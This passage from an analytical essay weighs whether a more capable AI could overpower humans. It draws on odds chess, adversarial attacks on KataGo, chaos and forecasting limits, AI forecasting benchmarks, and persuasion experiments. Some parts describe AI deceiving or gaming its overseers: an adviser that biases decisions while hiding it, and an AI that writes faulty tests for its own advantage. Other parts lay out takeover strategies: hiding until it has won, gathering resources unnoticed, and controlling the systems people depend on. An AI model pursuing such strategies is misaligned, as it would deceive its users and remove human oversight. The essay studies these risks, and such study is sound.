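| David Navara, 2024 | No knight | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
| Awonder Liang, 2024 | No knight | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | No knight | 60 min + 30 sec | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | No knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
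| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | No rook | 3 min + 2 sec | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | No rook | 90 min + 30 sec | Won 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | No queen, opponent missing a knight | 3 min + 1 sec | Lost 14–20 |

All the named players are grandmasters. The Navara, Liang and Benjamin scores come from *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, an article on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, which notes that Navara faced the ordinary version of Leela, not one adapted for odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473, and Leela moved almost instantly. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports the Nakamura matches and adds that Nakamura drew an even faster match in which Leela started without a queen.

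*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes slow games between human players with an average rating of 2166 and the chess engine Leela, which ran on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. When Leela started without a rook, nobody beat it without scoring at least 97% on a computer measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90–92%. In earlier blitz games at the same handicap, Leela scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. The report estimates that at these odds, playing slow games instead of blitz is worth about 600 rating points to the human.

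Xiong's win came in a public challenge that offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that several other grandmasters failed, and that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, before the organisers gave the players more time. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, wrote these reports, so they aren't independent. But the games took place on a public website, and he reports the losses too.

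These results badly weaken titotal's original finding. A commenter on his post quotes Kaufman's March 2025 estimate that a human needed an online blitz rating of about 2550 to break even against Leela when it played without its queen. titotal's rating on the same site was 1200. His more general claim still holds, since Benjamin and Xiong show that a large enough material advantage can let a player beat a much better one. But engineers increased the advantage needed in about two years by training engines to play with less material.

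But everyone in the table was an unaided human, so the results are poor evidence about matched opponents. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international-master strength, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Stronger players waste less of their advantage. An opponent as good as Leela would waste almost none, so Leela would probably lose nearly every game to it after starting without a rook.

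Kaufman thinks the odds versions would still do better than ordinary programs against other engines, because avoiding trades helps the side with fewer pieces against any opponent. Being behind 9 to 8, for example, is better than being behind 5 to 4. But he expects the benefit to be smaller than against humans, and a bad position is still bad when a program handles it better. If defenders have AI as capable as the attacker's, their extra resources should therefore help them more than the same resources would help human defenders.

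### Weaker programs that beat KataGo

A single rating can hide a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. A commenter on titotal's post said, from his own experience, that KataGo running on consumer hardware could give the world's best players a three- or four-stone head start and still have an even game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat them. Their best method was the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

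The attack worked even when KataGo had time to examine up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then retrained the attackers, and one won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, which was searching 16 times as many positions per move. The attacks had become less reliable, but the training had not removed the vulnerability.

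KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so a player can lose to an opponent with far less general ability. The Elo system can't represent this cycle because, as Jones points out, it assumes that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third.

The attackers did have a large advantage, because they could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked and the copy didn't learn from its losses. Defenders who held a copy of a dangerous AI's parameters could look for its weaknesses in the same way, even if their own systems were less capable. An AI could do the same to any defensive system it managed to copy. An attack like this would be much harder to prepare against an opponent that the attacker can't study beforehand, or one that changes after its first defeat.

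### From board games to the world

One argument that skill matters more outside games is that games are simple. Chess may have a limit on how much skill can help, as tic-tac-toe does, though a higher one. One commenter under titotal's post argues that the real world has so many more possible situations and actions that people are like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. If so, even highly capable AIs would be far from perfect play, and one could be much better than another. Jones's results give this some support, since the gap between random and perfect play was larger on larger Hex boards.

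However, more room for skill doesn't by itself make draws less likely. Chess has vastly more positions than checkers, yet its strongest programs still draw most of their balanced games. A small Hex board leaves very little room for skill and never produces a draw. The chance of a draw depends on whether the weaker side has some way to avoid defeat, such as a blocked position in chess or a secure border in a war. We can't infer that from the size of the world and would need evidence about particular kinds of conflict.

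Fixed rules restrict the stronger player in other ways. titotal says that the real world's secrets, new technology and betrayals all favour the more intelligent side. Another commenter points out that an intelligent party with few resources wouldn't accept an open fight. It would first hide, make alliances and gather strength, which a player in odds chess can't do. Chess players also take turns, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent gains a limited advantage because it has to wait for each reply. Outside chess, it could act many times before unaided people respond, but defenders with equally fast AI could act just as quickly.

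Conflicts outside games, however, rarely start equal, and the imbalance can be far greater than a missing queen in chess. An AI that people discover early might face all the world's armed forces while depending on its opponents for electricity and computers. Some of titotal's readers replied that a superintelligent AI would avoid discovery until it had already won. They also have to assume that the AI can gather resources without being noticed by anyone, including the defenders' own AI, which would be looking for it.

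Luck also affects a single conflict more than it affects a rating. Stockfish won twelve titles with a small edge because each final lasted a hundred games. If each final had been a single game, its opponents would have won some of those titles without being any better.

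## Does unpredictability limit the value of superior planning?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that unpredictability limits how much a superior planner can gain. A chess program can search many moves ahead because the rules fix every legal reply. Someone planning to run or seize a country can't list every possible response, and unforeseen events can ruin the plan.

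Barak and Edelman claim that the returns to processing information diminish as the planning horizon grows. Their "horizon" includes how far ahead a plan extends, how complex it is and how many people it involves. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated forecast is much more accurate than a simple one. Further ahead, both become less accurate, until the system is unpredictable and neither does better than a rule of thumb, such as expecting the usual weather for the season. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting follows the same pattern, but they describe their graph of it as a cartoon, and it does not show measured data.

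They therefore expect AI to have its largest advantage in work that people can check soon after it is done, like designing a bridge or writing software. In their view, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They accept that an AI might make long-term plans, but doubt that those plans would be much better than those of people with AI tools.

This is a version of the ceiling claim, limited to forecasting and planning.

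### How fast small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

error(*t*) = initial error × e^(λ*t*)

Here *t* is time and λ is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which happens at

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely begins with an error one thousandth the size. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, that error needs about ten doublings to reach the size of the original one, so the extra precision extends the forecast by about 20 days. A millionfold gain in precision extends it by about 40 days.

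In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages for the same place do better. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because exponential growth in computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder, a pattern they call logarithmic returns.

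*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a smaller case, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. A thousandfold gain in precision would therefore extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics limits how far precision can improve.

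It is much less clear how well the formula fits politics or business. Barak and Edelman say they don't mean "chaotic" in the full formal sense, and they don't say how fast errors grow in a company or a country. Even in a truly chaotic system, people can often predict averages, as they do with climate, though Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the averages drift unpredictably too. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but how strongly it affects behaviour is an open question.

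In a comment on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos erases information about a system's starting point only if the system stays within bounds, as the weather does. She argued that wealth and technology have no upper limit on the relevant scale, and that economic growth has continued for a long time without leveling off. Barak replied that a fairly simple rule captures such trends about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise in the long run.

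His reply applies to forecasting but not to gathering resources. Someone who doubles their wealth this year will probably be better off in ten years than they would have been otherwise, even if nobody can predict how they will use the money. A planner can therefore gain from acting early without knowing what will happen.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from people, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The study reports average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests for men who later entered various occupations.

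| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
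| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman believe that politicians and chief executives make the longest-range decisions, but both groups scored lower than doctors and economists. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The test could not have shown that result. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so a group of men who all got top marks would average only two standard deviations above the mean.

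A larger problem is that firms choose executives for many qualities. As one commenter on the essay noted, selecting for other qualities as well as intelligence lowers the average intelligence of those selected, even if more intelligence helps at every level. Suppose firms hire the most suitable person in every thousand, suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with test scores, and both follow a bell curve. The people hired would score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, the same as the Swedish executives. Yet someone who scored three standard deviations above the mean would be about eleven times as likely to get the job as someone with an average score.

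The table also contains evidence against the horizon claim. Among chief executives, average scores rise with the size of the firm, and running a larger firm should involve more people and longer plans. Doctors and engineers may not have shorter horizons than executives, either. One reader of the essay pointed out that many companies concentrate on the next quarter, while scientists may follow a programme for decades. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

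In a footnote, Barak and Edelman consider the objection that companies might do better with smarter executives. They reply that, given how much companies already pay executives, it would be odd if every company were failing to hire smarter ones. This is a fair point about the people available to hire, but it is weak evidence about an AI whose ability is far outside the human range, or one that combines high intelligence with the other qualities that boards look for.

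### Steering without a long forecast

A planner who can reassess every morning needs to forecast much less than one who must commit to the whole project on the first day. If errors double every two days, an uncorrected error grows about 33,000-fold in 30 days. If the planner measures the error each day and brings it back to its starting size, the error never exceeds that size by more than about 41%, however long the project lasts.

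Similarly, Heninger notes that expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for ramps that score points and return the ball to them, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill. Several commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* drew the opposite conclusion, since the experts control the game well without predicting a dozen bounces. One quoted Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue.

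Another commenter compared pinball with fusion reactors. The plasma in a reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple controllers can hold it because they react quickly. Fast reactions can therefore make up for poor predictions, and so can strong interventions.

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion about economic decisions. In their model, a decision-maker receives new forecasts every period and can adjust to them, but large, sudden changes cost disproportionately more than gradual ones. Good short-run forecasts can be much more valuable than good long-run ones, even if adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

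In a takeover attempt, frequent correction works only if the AI survives its mistakes. Its opponents can also correct course. Unlike the weather, which doesn't respond to a forecaster, defenders who check every morning may notice that an attacker has gained ground and change their plans.

A planner can also make the environment easier to predict. The commenter who discussed fusion suggested that a government worried about hurricanes could change tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people live on the coast when a storm arrives. It wouldn't need to forecast any particular storm. An AI seeking power might similarly try to control the systems that people depend on, because it could then predict what those systems would do.

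A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that a superintelligent AI with no advantage in long-range planning would instead make short plans in areas where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. This objection is a problem for Barak and Edelman's argument because they expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking. Another reader added that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so showing that most such strategies fail wouldn't rule out a takeover.

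All these replies assume that an AI can win without predicting everything. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* wrote that an AI only needs to beat humans, not physics. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. If errors double every two days and one general can foresee events ten days ahead, a rival with twice the precision can foresee them twelve days ahead, and the extra two days might be enough to occupy a bridge first.

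The same arithmetic helps a weaker defender. Because of chaos, an attacker whose measurements are a thousand times more precise than the defender's can predict only 20 days further ahead. The outcome depends on what the attacker can do with those 20 days.

A small forecasting edge can earn money in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. One developer at a rival company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may explain much of it.

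### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting tournaments show that the most skilled participants, known as superforecasters, can predict human affairs further ahead than others. Hindustan Times reports that in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

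If errors in world affairs doubled every two days, 240 extra days of foresight would require 2¹²⁰ times the precision, which no human could have. So either errors in politics and economics grow much more slowly than in the weather example, or the regular forecasters were far from the limit of what anyone could predict. Both possibilities leave more room for skill than the weather comparison suggests.

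AI systems have recently caught up with superforecasters on at least some questions. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events. About half the questions come from prediction platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The test uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

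In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, 0.101. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on the prediction-platform questions, where AI had previously been weaker.

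"Indistinguishable" means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the result, raised this problem in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It added in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons.

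ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction platforms. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system can therefore look as good as a superforecaster on these questions by staying close to the market price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI and people on the same questions at nearly the same time. For each question, it compares the probabilities that a team of AI systems and a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability), so a negative score means that the Pros did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives these averages:

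| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

At a score of −20, if the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%, the AI team typically gave it about 65%. At −1.25, the AI team gave it about 79%. The spring 2026 comparison covered 99 questions, all about events due by the end of May. They came from a tournament that asked questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros' remaining lead was not statistically significant. But when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros still finished above every AI system.

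Progress was also quick in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the platform's own fairly simple AI systems came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Both, though, ranked in the lower half of participants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. More specialised systems then took first, second and fifth place in the cup that ended in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

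The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. The cup's questions also extend only about four months ahead. AI systems this good haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly on questions that take years to resolve, which matter most for Barak and Edelman's claim.

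Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the planner takes one action instead of another. Most tournament questions are only about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

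### Has AI outperformed trained forecasters?

These results can test a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

The prediction has held so far. In the strongest results, AI matches superforecasters or comes close to a team of Pros, and neither is a meaningful lead. The cup victory was over individuals who chose to enter, not a trained team. The prediction is also about geopolitics, while these overall scores include questions about petrol prices and company results.

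But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a lasting limit, and the AI team closed most of a large gap in about a year. AI scores should level off close to human scores if people are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, and should soon pull ahead otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would provide a fairer comparison. A clear and repeated AI lead over a well-equipped human team on geopolitical questions would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong.

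Even if accuracy levels off, AI forecasts are much faster and cheaper than human ones. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A planner that often corrects course could update its forecasts about a thousand times in that week. Its opponents could do the same if they had access to a similar service and could act on the results as quickly.

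## Are people equipped with AI tools equal opponents?

Barak and Edelman object to the usual description of humans losing control to AI as a battle between machines and people, because the people would use every tool they had, including other AI. They therefore compare an AI that pursues its own long-term goals with humans helped by AI that doesn't.

### Short-term and long-term AI

Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. A goal is long-term if it needs planning on the scale of a world takeover, which might involve founding companies, winning elections in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, unlike choosing a mix of stocks to hold for a week.

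Short-term AI can still act without supervision, for example by driving a car or trading shares. People can judge each piece of its work separately, without waiting years to see how a strategy turns out.

Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from humanity only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company that used only AI with short-term goals ("short-term AI") would be at a severe disadvantage. They think the second is necessary because the AI would have to overpower people who had short-term AI to help them. If short-term AI were just as good at engineering, research and hacking, people could get most of the same abilities from AI that had no long-term goals.

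The second hypothesis is probably stronger than a takeover requires. In Tullock's formula, a side that is only 10% stronger wins 87% of the time when the exponent *r* is 20. A long-term AI with a small advantage might therefore win such a contest, even if short-term AI is also powerful.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can simulate the results of a decision and recommend one, but it has to explain how the decision improves something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

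An AI chief executive could instead choose a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm follows it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program sacrificing its queen, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that boards would blindly trust such a strategy. They also doubt it would work, because of the limits on prediction discussed in the previous section. They conclude that the AI firm would have little advantage, if any.

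They add that a solution is usually easier to check than to find. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. A human executive might similarly understand and adopt a plan that only an AI could devise. But unlike quantum mechanics, a ten-year strategy can't be tested in a laboratory today, only after much of the ten years has passed. Checking therefore helps least with the long-term decisions that are supposed to separate the two firms.

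The AI executive might also win by making thousands of ordinary decisions a little better or faster than its rival, without an elaborate strategy.

In practice, the two firms might also become hard to tell apart. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees human chief executives who can leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. A firm run that way could match the AI firm, but its human executive would contribute little.

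### Why tools might keep people competitive

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* that the important property is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people have repeatedly gained power through technology. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that advances in AI can improve both AI and the abilities of people who use it.

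Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits on knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. More calculation leads to better chess moves, but it can't replace the results of a drug trial that nobody has run.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate election forecasts, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on more than biology. A trained team with polls and computers can forecast an election, which a person from the savanna couldn't do. This explains how people have improved so far, but not why a person with an AI would keep up with an AI that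 works alone.

Grace also argues that human power comes from more than individual intelligence. She imagines that Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, can have drinks sent from across the oceans. Bob benefits from knowledge other people accumulated and ways they learned to work together. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace infers that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society achieves.

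But AI systems may be able to use the same sources of power. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents can also form groups and use or create technology. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Her argument therefore supports a lasting human advantage only if people deny AI systems something, such as legal rights, well-placed jobs or the money their work earns.

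She also compares AI agents directly with people who use non-agentic AI, meaning systems that do cognitive work without pursuing goals of their own. She lists three advantages that the agents might have:

- An equivalent tool might not exist, if developers can't train a system that capable without producing an agent.
- An agent can fit every step of a job to its final purpose, while a tool that handles one step doesn't know what the job is for.
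- Using one's own ability is easier than using a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use it more often than someone who has to take out a calculator.

Grace thinks the third advantage matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. Mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but a large financial decision is worth getting out a calculator for. She expects agents to have a substantial advantage in rapid exchanges and fast-changing strategic situations, but perhaps only a small one in large, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

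She argues that a smaller gap between agents and people with tools would slow any loss of human control, leaving time to respond, for example by subsidising human involvement. She doesn't claim that people with tools would be better than agents. Her argument is less reassuring in a conflict made up of rapid exchanges, where she expects agents to do best.

### When the person slows the team down

Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of review by a manager. AI that works 100 times faster cuts the nine hours to about five and a half minutes, but the review still takes an hour. A rival that also uses the AI for the review finishes the whole job in six minutes, about eleven times faster. Anthropic's report that human code review had become a bottleneck suggests that this is already a practical problem.

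The delay from human review matters much less in a slow contest. An hour's review each day hardly affects a plan that takes a year. But in a cyberattack that lasts minutes, defenders would have to let their AI act before anyone reviewed its decisions.

People can also make the team's decisions worse. Suppose a person sometimes overrules an AI, and each good change helps as much as each bad one hurts. The team then does better than the AI alone only if more than half of those changes are good. That is harder to achieve as the AI improves, because it makes fewer mistakes for the person to correct.

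Chess players have competed with the help of computers for decades. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. Kasparov said he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so giving both players the same tools had removed the stronger player's advantage. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters to win it. Skill at working with the computers apparently mattered more than skill at chess.

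According to Barak and Edelman, human-engine teams consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2022, they wrote that no major tournament of this type seemed to have taken place since the release of AlphaZero, presumably because the human would have been superfluous. The lack of tournaments is only indirect evidence, but results between modern programs also suggest that a human partner would add very little. When Stockfish 16.1 played itself from balanced openings, each copy lost about 3% of its games. A partner who turned all those losses into draws without doing harm elsewhere would raise the program's score from 50% to only 51.5%. Even Magnus Carlsen, whose rating is about 700 points below Stockfish's, would struggle to tell its rare mistakes from good moves that he didn't understand.

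Chess probably exaggerates how quickly people stop being useful, because both the person and the program can see the whole board. A chief executive may know something that the company's AI doesn't, for example that an important supplier is about to quit. People also have authority that doesn't depend on skill. Someone who can no longer improve an AI's plans may still be able to refuse them or cut off its funding.

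If its AI tools are good enough, a team can match an autonomous AI by following the tools' advice. This makes the team an equal opponent, but its members then rely on judgement they can't fully check.

### Longer tasks and less loyal tools

Barak and Edelman had technical reasons to expect that much of the most capable AI would pursue short-term goals. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, it learns very little from an attempt that hits a dead end. If each step carries a 1% chance of a dead end, about 37% of attempts would get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 would get through 1,000. AlphaZero could learn this way partly because chess allows few moves at a time and the program could return to a position and try something else, whereas no one can return to an earlier point in a political campaign.

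Barak and Edelman also argued that training on short tasks won't reliably produce an AI with long-term goals unless those goals help with the short tasks. In their example, a developer trains an AI programmer by rewarding it separately for each piece of code that passes its tests. Once deployed, the AI also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test that lowers its current score but makes later tasks easier, but its training gave it no reason to do so. They conceded in a footnote that training on short episodes might still produce long-term goals by accident, but thought that avoiding this would be easier than aligning an AI designed to have long-term goals.

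The technical argument has weakened since 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it widely to train language models, including on software tasks with many steps. In software, as in chess, a model can return to an earlier state and try again, and a developer can reward progress along the way.

Many of these tasks are still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, even when they take an AI eight hours, because someone can test the finished program straight away. No one can test a plan for a company's next decade that quickly. But customers have good reason to delegate whole projects instead of checking every piece. As projects get longer, people make fewer of the decisions, and a firm that uses short-term AI becomes more like the fully automated firm it competes with.

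A separate objection is that the tools might work against their users. If people rely on an AI adviser that shares their opponent's goals, better advice on ordinary matters only makes them more dependent on it. The adviser could mislead them without lying openly, by slightly overrating one option in decisions whose results take years to appear, where bias would be hard to distinguish from bad luck.

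Barak and Edelman suggest that researchers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system without its goals. Work on this was at an early stage when they wrote. Grace expects that people who can't verify an AI's values will often prefer a person with a simpler tool, unless the AI is far better. That caution is a disadvantage in a competition, because a rival that accepts the risk gets the stronger system.

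### Persuasion

An AI that was much better than people at persuasion could overcome some of its disadvantages in resources and position by winning human allies. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, which they compare to trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, counts this among the predictions that evidence has falsified or will soon falsify.

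The most extensive comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

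The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Top performers could win up to £1,000.

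The table shows how far each human group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
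| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups. These results suggest that skilled people are not close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text.

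The coached debaters had already lost to AI. They practised against it for two four-hour sessions, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

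Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing more text faster, rather than from knowing better what to say in a short message. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

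The finding suggests that a person could do much better by sending text that an AI had written. The experiment didn't allow this, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting. Even the coached debaters had no AI help during their conversations. The results compare AI with well-trained people, but not with people using AI tools, the comparison Barak and Edelman think matters. A person who passed on an AI's messages might match it, but the person would be unnecessary, like a grandmaster who played every move Stockfish suggested.

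The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

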